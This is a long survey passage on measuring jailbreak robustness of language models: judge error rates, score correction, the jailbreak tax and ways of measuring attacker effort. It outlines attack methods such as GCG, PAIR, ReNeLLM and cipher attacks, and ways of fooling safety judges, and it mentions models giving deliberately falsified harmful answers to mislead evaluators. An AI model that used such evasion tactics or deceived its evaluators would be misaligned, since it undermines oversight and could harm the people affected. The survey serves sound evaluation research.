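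A general model can also act as the judge by following written instructions. This is flexible, but the wording of the instructions can greatly affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with each. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe with every version, but the order of the models in the middle changed. For example, GLM-5 ranked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some versions and safer with others.

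Most of this variation probably came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The wording therefore matters less to a tester who mainly cares about weapons than the overall range suggests. Zhang had no human labels, and so couldn't determine which version was right.

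Better instructions may not override a judge model's built-in standard of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a safety definition that differed from that standard. This is a problem for developers whose policies differ from the usual one. *ADVERSA* (2026) also raises the concern that a judge's own refusal training may lead it to undercount successful jailbreaks.

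Human experts are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In the GuidedBench study, two experts gave the same verdict on 93% of 700 responses. People without specialist knowledge can be fooled. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models respond to jailbreaks with instructions that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors. These responses fooled every popular automatic judge in the study, and non-experts couldn't tell whether a chemical recipe was correct.

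### Scoring answers against a checklist

GuidedBench (ICLR 2026) gives the judge model a separate checklist for each request, listing the things and steps that a useful answer would have to contain. The checklists average 4.3 points. The judge only has to check whether each point appears in the response, which is easier than deciding whether the response is harmful overall. A response's score is the share of points it contains, and the benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores.

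The most effective of ten published attacks scored about 30% on GuidedBench, although earlier tests had reported success rates above 90% for some attacks. Part of this drop comes from GuidedBench's use of partial credit. If an attack gets half the points on every request, GuidedBench reports 50%, while an ordinary judge might count every response as a success and report 100%. Because GuidedBench also uses different requests, the drop doesn't show that two-thirds of the earlier successes were false alarms.

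A separate test on responses that were clearly failures gives better evidence on false alarms. When a response only rephrased the request, the refusal-phrase rule counted it as a success 88% of the time, HarmBench's scoring method 64% of the time, and the checklists 5% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because a model picked out these failures and a few did contain some harmful information, but the differences are large enough to strongly support using checklists.

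Checklists also made the choice of judge less important. When three different models did the judging, their scores varied at least 76% less with checklists than with the other methods. The three models also agreed with the human experts on 89% to 97% of responses, which suggests they were accurate as well as consistent. The main drawback is that someone has to write and review a checklist for every request. A checklist can also miss a harmful answer that reaches the goal in a way its writers didn't think of.

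### How judge errors change the score

Let α be the true success rate, which is what a perfect judge would report with one try per request. A share α of the attacks succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of those. The other 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the score the tester should expect:

Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed on half the requests to each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

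| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for B. System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its responses harmful. This can't be seen from the judge's overall accuracy, which combines the two kinds of mistake.

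Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study in which two judges often mistook one type of refusal from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that judge errors caused HarmBench's finding that attack success rates fall as answers get longer, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't make it harmless. They recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each system, and for each jailbreak when comparing attacks.

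False alarms matter most when a model is well defended. Suppose attacks truly succeed on 1% of requests, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The expected ASR is then 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. An FPR of 2% would be excellent compared with the four classifiers above, but it would still nearly triple this model's score.

### Judges do worse on attacked responses

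Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses, but jailbreaks produce unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses from four open-weight models, most of them produced under attack. Four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

That result is narrower than the title suggests, because people labelled only the responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This screening removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the responses in a typical test. The four judges would have scored much better with the refusals included. Still, the flagged responses determine the attack success rate, and by the paper's counts people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or about 22%.

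False alarms build up over many tries, so they especially inflate the scores of attacks like Best-of-N. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack but came last once the study multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful.

Adding more judges may not help, because on several requests the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The study suggests collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, so that one false alarm matters less. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time. Using only those requests would make scores more reliable but leave out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

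A response can also be designed to mislead a judge. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each harmful response, WildGuard, the most accurate of their four classifiers, missed every one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on judges and 8 defences across 13 models, and no defence was best on every measure. Most attackers have no reason to fool a tester's judge, but they do have reason to fool the similar classifiers that companies use as filters in their products. If a test's judge is the same classifier as the product's filter, the test would record a jailbreak that fools the filter as a failed attack.

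### Correcting a score

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can run backwards. Solving it for α gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30). Both come to 0.5, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. Multiplying by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, is simpler, but it removes the false alarms without adding back the successes that the judge missed, so it would give 38% for A and 45% for B.

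The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR. With a difference of 60 points, as here, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected ASR. With a difference of 10 points, it becomes a 10-point error. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and no correction can recover the true ASR. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the variance.

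The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible, if the measured ASR is lower than the FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study from another field, sets such results to zero. In a jailbreak test, a clearly negative result more likely means that the FPR was measured on responses unlike the ones in the test.

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark shows both problems. On attacked items, its judge had a TPR of 82.9% and an FPR of 29.7%, and it flagged 39.93% of responses as violations. The correction reduces that to about 19%. If the true FPR were 25% instead, the corrected figure would be about 26%, so a modest error in the FPR changes the result a lot. The same error rates can't be used to correct the no-attack baseline, because the judge flagged only 20.11% of those responses, which is below the FPR and would make the corrected rate negative.

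Comparing two models is harder still, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Labelling responses is expensive, so a tester might measure the error rates on one model and reuse them for the other. In the example above, applying A's error rates to B would give B a corrected rate of 73% and widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler found a real case of this with biology exam questions. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was 38 points on one model's answers and only 9 on the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models reversed their ranking, and the result looked statistically convincing. The PPI++ method performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, but it needs labelled responses from every model in the comparison.

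### When the request isn't harmful

A test whose base requests aren't harmful is invalid even if the judge makes no errors. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak methods. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests, while seven were borderline and two did not violate it.

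Many of the ten only asked whether the model *could* do something the policy forbids. One asked if the model could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 took this to be about marketing and asked for more details. A judge that counts any non-refusal as a success would record that reply as a jailbreak.

Including harmless requests in a benchmark also rewards over-refusal. Suppose 20 of 100 base requests are harmless. A model that answers those 20 and refuses the rest gets an ASR of 20%, while a model that refuses everything gets 0%. The second model looks safer, although both refused every harmful request.

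Some requests count as harmful only in certain places or under certain policies. Beyer and colleagues found that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend using only content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a test doesn't penalise a developer for a deliberate policy choice.

Few existing requests pass a strict review. GuidedBench started with 1,823 requests from six datasets and kept 200, most of them reworded. It excluded requests too vague to have a definite answer and those that a rewording could make harmless, which FAR.AI also excluded from its technical requests. GuidedBench's main set includes only requests that the models refused when asked plainly, so it leaves out any harmful requests that they would have answered without an attack.

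### Is a jailbroken answer any use?

An answer can violate the policy without helping the attacker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. GuidedBench checks that an answer includes the necessary steps, but those steps can still be wrong.

Checking whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and may itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained some models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, and reworded sums so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost:

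Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without a jailbreak

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions the model didn't refuse. If a model gets 90% of questions right without the jailbreak and 45% with it, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that use another model to rewrite the request caused the largest losses. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the reworded sums because of its own safety training, jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax, so two attacks with the same ASR could differ greatly in how much they helped an attacker. The tax wasn't lower for larger models either, at least among the three sizes of Llama 3.1 that the team compared.

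Newer models have weakened the some reassurance these results gave developers that an attacker who got past the safeguards might still get a bad answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of thinking.

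The two studies differ on whether the tax is lower for more capable models, probably in part because they used different attacks. In the later study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Haiku often failed to decode the question. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku couldn't, so it lost less. The attacks that did the most damage in 2025 rewrote the question itself, and a more capable model can't recover details that the rewriting has removed. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

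On most of the models, the strongest attack was also among those that reduced accuracy least. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for getting past filters, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filter on the three models that the filter protects. Versions that evaded the filter more successfully didn't reduce accuracy further.

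Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to release, shouldn't assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. The evidence is strong for multiple-choice questions but weaker for longer tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy nearly twice as much on the questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a series of steps, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

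Neither study measured accuracy on truly harmful requests, so a model that deliberately falsifies dangerous answers could still do well on their questions. To claim that jailbroken answers are useless, a developer would need to test its current model with the strongest known attack on tasks close to those it worries about, and have experts check the results.

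## How can different attackers' effort be put on one scale?

Giving every attack the same number of tries doesn't equalize the attackers' effort. A template attack sends one message per try, while GCG, which searches for text to add to a request, needs a long computation before each try. If each step of the search checks 128 candidate texts, a 500-step search runs a model on 64,000 candidates to produce one prompt. A human red-teamer might send a few dozen messages but spend a whole day working them out.

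Testers mostly measure effort in calls to the target model, computation or expert time. An attack can seem to take little effort by one of these measures and a lot by another.

### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model per request. Every attacker without the model's weights has to call the target, and testers can count the calls exactly even when the model is closed. Calls are also scarce, because services limit them and may suspend accounts.

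Every response counts as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and replies that an attack uses only to warm up. The attack on each request ends at the first success or when the calls run out. Using these rules, He and colleagues re-tested eleven published attacks on five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. For the eight attacks that can keep producing new prompts, the table gives average success rates and ranks on JailbreakBench's 100 requests.

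| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6th) | 24.4% (6th) | 55.0% (4th) | 77.2% (3rd) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% (4th) | 26.6% (5th) | 44.6% (5th) | 60.6% (5th) |
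| PAIR | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% (7th) | 10.0% (8th) | 33.8% (7th) | 44.2% (7th) |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% (5th) | 17.4% (7th) | 30.2% (8th) | 39.8% (8th) |

PAIR, which rewrites the request after each refusal, ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP beats Best-of-N at five calls but does worse at 100, so researchers running honest studies with different call limits could reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger. Small gaps, such as the 1.4 points between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 100 calls, are too uncertain to determine which attack ranks higher.

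The other three attacks use fixed templates. One of them, CodeAttack, hides the request in a programming task. Its eight templates succeeded on 91.2% of requests on average, with at most eight calls each. Even with 100 calls, only ReNeLLM did better. But a count of calls leaves out the work of writing the templates.

ReNeLLM also does much of its computation before it calls the target. An attacker model rewrites the request, a filter checks that the rewritten version is still harmful, and ReNeLLM tries again if it isn't. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM broke 60% of requests with one call to the target, but it made about 17 calls to the attacker model per request. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target to reach 60%, but only about seven to the attacker model. ReNeLLM would suit an attacker who fears losing an account, while PAIR would suit one short of computing power. He et al. report both kinds of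 call, but neither total includes the checks by ReNeLLM's filter.

ReNeLLM's lead largely disappeared on newer closed models. With 20 calls and a different judge, it succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-5, 54% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%, so their averages were almost the same. The change of judge probably isn't the main reason, because ReNeLLM still succeeded on 96% and 83% of requests to the two gpt-oss models under the new judge.

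Calls also vary in length, but one with 10,000 tokens counts the same as one with 100. *Fair ASR* covers only single-message attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots robustness against the number of attempts, but each attempt can run over several turns, so ten attempts may involve many more than ten calls.

### Computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. The idea comes from cryptography, where the "work factor" of a system is the amount of computation needed to break it. For a language model with N parameters that processes L tokens, a standard approximation is:

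Operations ≈ 2 × N × L

Computing a gradient, as GCG does, adds roughly twice the compute of a forward pass. An attack's total compute includes the target, any attacker model, any gradients and the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues report it in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations.

They use these compute figures to draw a risk-compute curve. They limit an attack to one step per request, then two, and so on up to ten. At each limit, they calculate the average computation used per request and the share of requests broken, which they call the risk, and plot the pair as a point on the curve.

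Two numbers summarise the curve. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first limit where the attack has broken at least half the requests. Average efficiency is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. Its printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which would give an average success rate. The published values are rates per TFLOP, so Ehghaghi and colleagues seem to have divided by computation a second time.

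One of their comparisons is between Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and a version of it with extra safety training. They used 200 requests from HarmBench to attack both models with PAIR, GCG and JailBroken, which picks from eight templates.

| Attack | Broken within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Average efficiency (thousandths per TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98%, then 75% after training | 31.3, then 44.8 | 16.6, then 7.6 |
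| JailBroken | 86%, then 83% | 21.2, then 24.5 | 22.1, then 16.0 |
| GCG | 36%, then 67% | not reached, then 189.0 | 0.9, then 2.1 |

The safety training would appear to have worked if tested only with PAIR, but to have backfired if tested only with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model was unprepared for GCG's strange strings because the training used attacks in ordinary language.

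An attacker who can choose among the three would pick whichever works best. The highest success rate fell from 98% to 83%, so the training helped against that attacker. But the minimum computation needed to break half the requests rose by only about 16%, because JailBroken still worked nearly as well as before. Reaching 50% with GCG took almost eight times as much computation as with JailBroken, so the new weakness matters less than the rise from 36% to 67% suggests.

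GCG also needs a model's weights, but an attacker can run the search on one model and use the result on another. Text that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on a model with half a billion parameters jailbroke Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests. Counting calls to Qwen3-8B would leave out nearly all the work behind that attack, while counting computation includes it.

Measuring effort by computation can make larger models look harder to jailbreak than they are, because they take more operations to run. The compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study, but the largest is about 15 times the size. Most of that rise probably reflects the compute needed to run the larger model, although it also resisted better, with GCG's success rate falling from 99% to 73%. On a hosted service, users pay per token and may never bear the cost of that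 compute directly.

The judge can also account for most of the total computation. It has eight billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens at each step, while the target writes about 250. By the paper's formula, judging a response from a target of the same size takes about eight times as much computation as generating it. An attacker who reads the response themselves wouldn't need this computation.

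Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has, so they can't calculate how much compute an attack on it uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters.

An overall figure for attack effort can also hide types of harm that take little effort to elicit. In the safety-trained Qwen model, the computation JailBroken needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between harm categories, with cybercrime needing far less than harassment.

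### Expert time

Counting calls or computation leaves out the hours a person spends inventing an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

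UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no result would have made the two systems look equally weak. The time needed to jailbreak them differed by a factor of about forty.

Xander Davies of the institute called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk that month. Davies (2025) explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. An attack time is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the kind of harm. Times also varied among recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

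The fortyfold figure also comes from only one evaluation of each system, and luck affects how quickly anyone finds a flaw. If search times varied like the wait for a random event, about one in twenty pairs of equally hard systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, particularly since the second system required a new attack, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40.

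In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier one.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks it learned of, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

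These times can't extend the trend from ten minutes to seven hours, because that trend was for biological misuse. The GPT-5.6 testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see in real time how the filters labelled each message, which a real attacker couldn't do. With only ordinary access, they might have needed much longer.

OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. With the best jailbreak these searches found, the model solved 10% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. Yet UK AISI's experts, with their inside view, often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that worked on long cyber tasks. The two results use different measures of success, so they can't be used to convert chip hours into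 expert hours. But they do show that even a very large automated search doesn't rule out an attack that a few skilled people can find in a day.

### Does a more capable model take more effort to break?

UK AISI found only a weak link between models' capability and their resistance to attacks, although smarter models might be expected to recognise harmful requests better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), so a straight line based on capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies noted that the trend is slightly positive.

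A capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a cipher that its weaker monitor can't read. UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. The gap between five hours and ten minutes for different harms supports this, because both times are for the same model, with the same capability.

The correlation is based on the average success rate of attacks from a competition on AI agents, so it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. But it's still a good reason not to treat a high capability score as a substitute for a safeguard test.

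### When a search finds nothing

If a team spends 40 hours attacking a model and finds no universal jailbreak, it should record that its search would have taken more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such a result censored because the observation stopped before the event happened. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the same kind of result in dollars, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 for two models.

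Other ways of recording a failed search can mislead. When He and colleagues average the number of calls, they count a failed search as having used its whole budget. Rainbow Teaming failed on every HarmBench request to gpt-oss-120b, so its average is the full 100 calls, which could be mistaken for the number of calls needed for a success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues do the opposite and write "∞" when an attack doesn't reach 50% risk. They give GCG this mark on the original Qwen3-4B, although it had broken 36% of requests when the test stopped after ten steps. Other studies run GCG for hundreds of steps, so it may well reach 50% if run for longer. It would be accurate to write "more than the computation spent" instead of "∞".

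Failed searches also complicate averages. In an invented example, five testers attack the same model. Three succeed after two, five and nine hours, and two give up after ten hours without succeeding.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the successes only | 5.3 hours |
| Average with each failure counted as ten hours | 7.2 hours |
| Median of all five | 9 hours |
| Total hours divided by successes | 12 hours |

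The first figure is too low because it leaves out the longest searches. The second is also too low, because the two unsuccessful testers would have needed more than ten hours. The median is nine hours however long those two would have taken. The last method estimates the true average only if the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, which is doubtful when testers learn as they go. If more than half the searches fail, the tester can report only that the median is above ten hours.

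If every search fails, the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Suppose a team finds no jailbreak in 100 hours. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a model that takes 33 hours to break on average would still survive 100 hours about 5% of the time. The next attacker could succeed much sooner, so 100 hours is a minimum only for that team's search.

How the hours are divided among people also matters. If the total is a thousand hours, 500 people with two hours each will mostly test their first ideas, while ten people with 100 hours each can build on what they learn.

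A minimum is sometimes enough to rank two models. If a team breaks model A after seven hours and stops attacking model B after 20 without success, B was harder for that team. If it stops attacking B after five hours, the order is unknown. The team should choose its stopping time beforehand, because testers who give up early on models that seem difficult will record short minimums where they should have recorded long ones.

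### How much depends on who is attacking?

UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. That is a plausible judgement, not a measured time. An attack that takes an expert seven hours might take a beginner weeks, or the beginner might never succeed.

Experts' skills also change over time. OpenAI works with the same outside red-teamers over many launches, and they bring techniques and knowledge of its safeguards from earlier models. They may therefore break a new model faster than newcomers would, even if its safeguards are stronger. Davies said that his team's attacks grow more sophisticated whenever defences improve. If UK AISI's testers became more skilled between the ten-minute attack and the seven-hour one, the ratio of 40 understates how much the safeguards improved.

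Automated attackers differ in skill too. He et al. repeated their tests with a different attacker model of about the same size. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's average success rate rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, which put it behind TAP. On HarmBench, AutoDAN's rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, but its average on HarmBench still fell from 81.3% to 78.4%, so changes of two or three points may be noise.

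Calls, computation and expert time would all be on one scale if they were converted into money, but the result depends on what the attacker's time is worth. Suppose an automated attack needs 10,000 calls at one cent each and no expert time, while a manual attack needs 50 calls and three hours of an expert's work. The automated attack costs $100 and the manual one costs 50 cents plus wages, so the manual attack is cheaper only if the expert earns less than about $33 an hour. A hobbyist might count those hours as free, while a company that hires red-teamers would find the automated attack much cheaper.

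All these scales mainly measure the effort of finding an attack, which may be far greater than the effort of using it. The ten-minute result relied on a jailbreak that someone else had already found and published. If the seven-hour attack became public and the developer didn't block it, a novice could copy it in minutes.

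## What must be held equal for a comparison to be fair?

Suppose one tester reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% for model A, and another reports 15% for model B. The gap could come from differences in the requests, settings or numbers of tries the testers used, rather than from model A being safer. Chance alone can also move either figure by several points.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

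For Chouldechova and colleagues, an ASR estimates a probability fixed by the criterion of success, the population of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. With one try per request, that probability can be written as

α = the probability that s(R; P) = 1

P is a request drawn from that population, and R is the system's response under attack. The criterion s equals 1 if the response actually gives the harmful help the request asks for. A test's judge only approximates s.

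Two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer if comparing the probabilities they estimate makes sense (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with an imaginary clinical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. With enough patients, this is good evidence that the new treatment helps people survive. But if the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, adding patients would not have made the comparison valid. Comparing the ASR of an attack allowed 392 tries with the ASR of an attack allowed one try has the same flaw.

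The definition of success also has to measure something worth knowing. A tester could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe and apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting score would not measure safety.

The second condition can fail even when a tester treats every model identically. Niloy and Rahaman sent the same 250 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they first judged the responses with a list of refusal phrases, the ASRs were 16.8% and 40.8%, a gap far too large to be chance. When they used an AI model as the judge, the ASRs were 17.2% and 18.4%. The list recognised only refusals typed with straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 were refusals typed with curly ones.

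### The same attacks or the same effort

A tester can treat two models equally by sending both the same attack prompts, or by giving a fresh attacker the same budget on each model, in which case the prompts will differ.

Suppose a tester attacks model A with up to 50 calls per request and gets it to comply with 30 of 100 harmful requests. The tester then sends the 30 successful prompts to model B, and 10 of them work. A fresh attack on B with the same budget might succeed on 35 of the 100 requests. In that case, B resists most of the prompts developed on A, but it is no harder to break than A when attacked directly.

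Running the same attacks on both models supports a claim such as "B resists this set of prompts better than A". This helps predict what happens when people copy jailbreaks from the internet, provided the set resembles what they copy. A developer worried about determined attackers needs a comparison at equal effort, which supports a claim such as "an attacker with this skill and budget breaks B more often than they break A".

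When every model is given the same attack prompts, the main danger is that the prompts may have been developed against one of those models. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Its red-teamers probed several leading models and then wrote 500 attack prompts. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that prompts selected this way are generally unfair to models similar to those probed. To limit the problem, they developed about a fifth of the prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth against models from other developers.

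Knight and colleagues also tested five open-weight models that had not been used in writing the prompts. Four scored within the range of the other models, and the fifth, DeepSeek R1, did worst of all. They take this as a sign of minimal bias. The result shows that the prompts work on new models, but not how much worse those models would have done against prompts developed on them. That difference can be large, as it was when Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks on other models.

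The same problem can arise with published attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests the GCG attack with five fixed pieces of text: two from the attack's designers, one generated on Vicuna 7B and two on Llama 2 7B. Every target receives the same five, but a close relative of Llama 2 may face a harder test than an unrelated model. A tester can avoid this by developing attacks on a model outside the comparison, or by assembling them without using any target, as Timm and colleagues did by randomly combining known techniques.

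Using the same requests and judge doesn't equalise attackers' effort, as He and colleagues point out, because many tests keep each attack's original search settings. The tester also has to choose a unit of effort, because equal calls and equal computation can give different results.

Human attackers add another problem because they learn. A team that breaks model A first will know more when it starts on model B, which makes B look weaker. Separate teams of similar skill would avoid this. If there is only one team, half its members can start with A and half with B.

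### Which system did the tester attack?

Some settings that differ between systems, such as the system prompt, affect the score more than the choice of model does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on seven small open-weight models in their default state. They then sent the same attack prompts again with a system prompt that gave the model one of five personalities unrelated to safety, such as conscientious or extraverted.

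Personality changes raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to as much as 58%, and lowered another attack's rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to as little as 2%. No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The conscientious personality raised the first attack's success rate on Llama 2 by 56 percentage points, but it raised a second attack's rate on the same model by only 4 points and left a third's unchanged.

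In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher ASR than the default. If the default were one of six interchangeable settings, it would have the highest ASR about a sixth of the time, so another setting would exceed it in 17 or 18 of the pairings. The count therefore doesn't show that the default is unusually safe. The size of the changes is more worrying than their frequency.

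Leaving out the system prompt can also change the score. When Beyer and colleagues removed it from one test of Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 47%. To compare the models themselves, a tester can run both with the same system prompt, ideally repeating the test with several different prompts. A comparison of products should keep each product's own system prompt.

The reasoning level is harder to equalise, because companies use the same label for different levels. In the test by Timm and colleagues, "high" was the top level for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only the second highest for GPT-5.5. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Raising the level for both models could therefore widen the gap between them, which is a reason to test more than one level.

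When settings can't be equal, it helps if the difference works against the conclusion. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and ran the other models at higher levels. Less reasoning usually makes a model easier to jailbreak, so the lower setting can't explain why they found no universal jailbreak on these two. The maximum answer length also varied, from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, but the shortest limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses.

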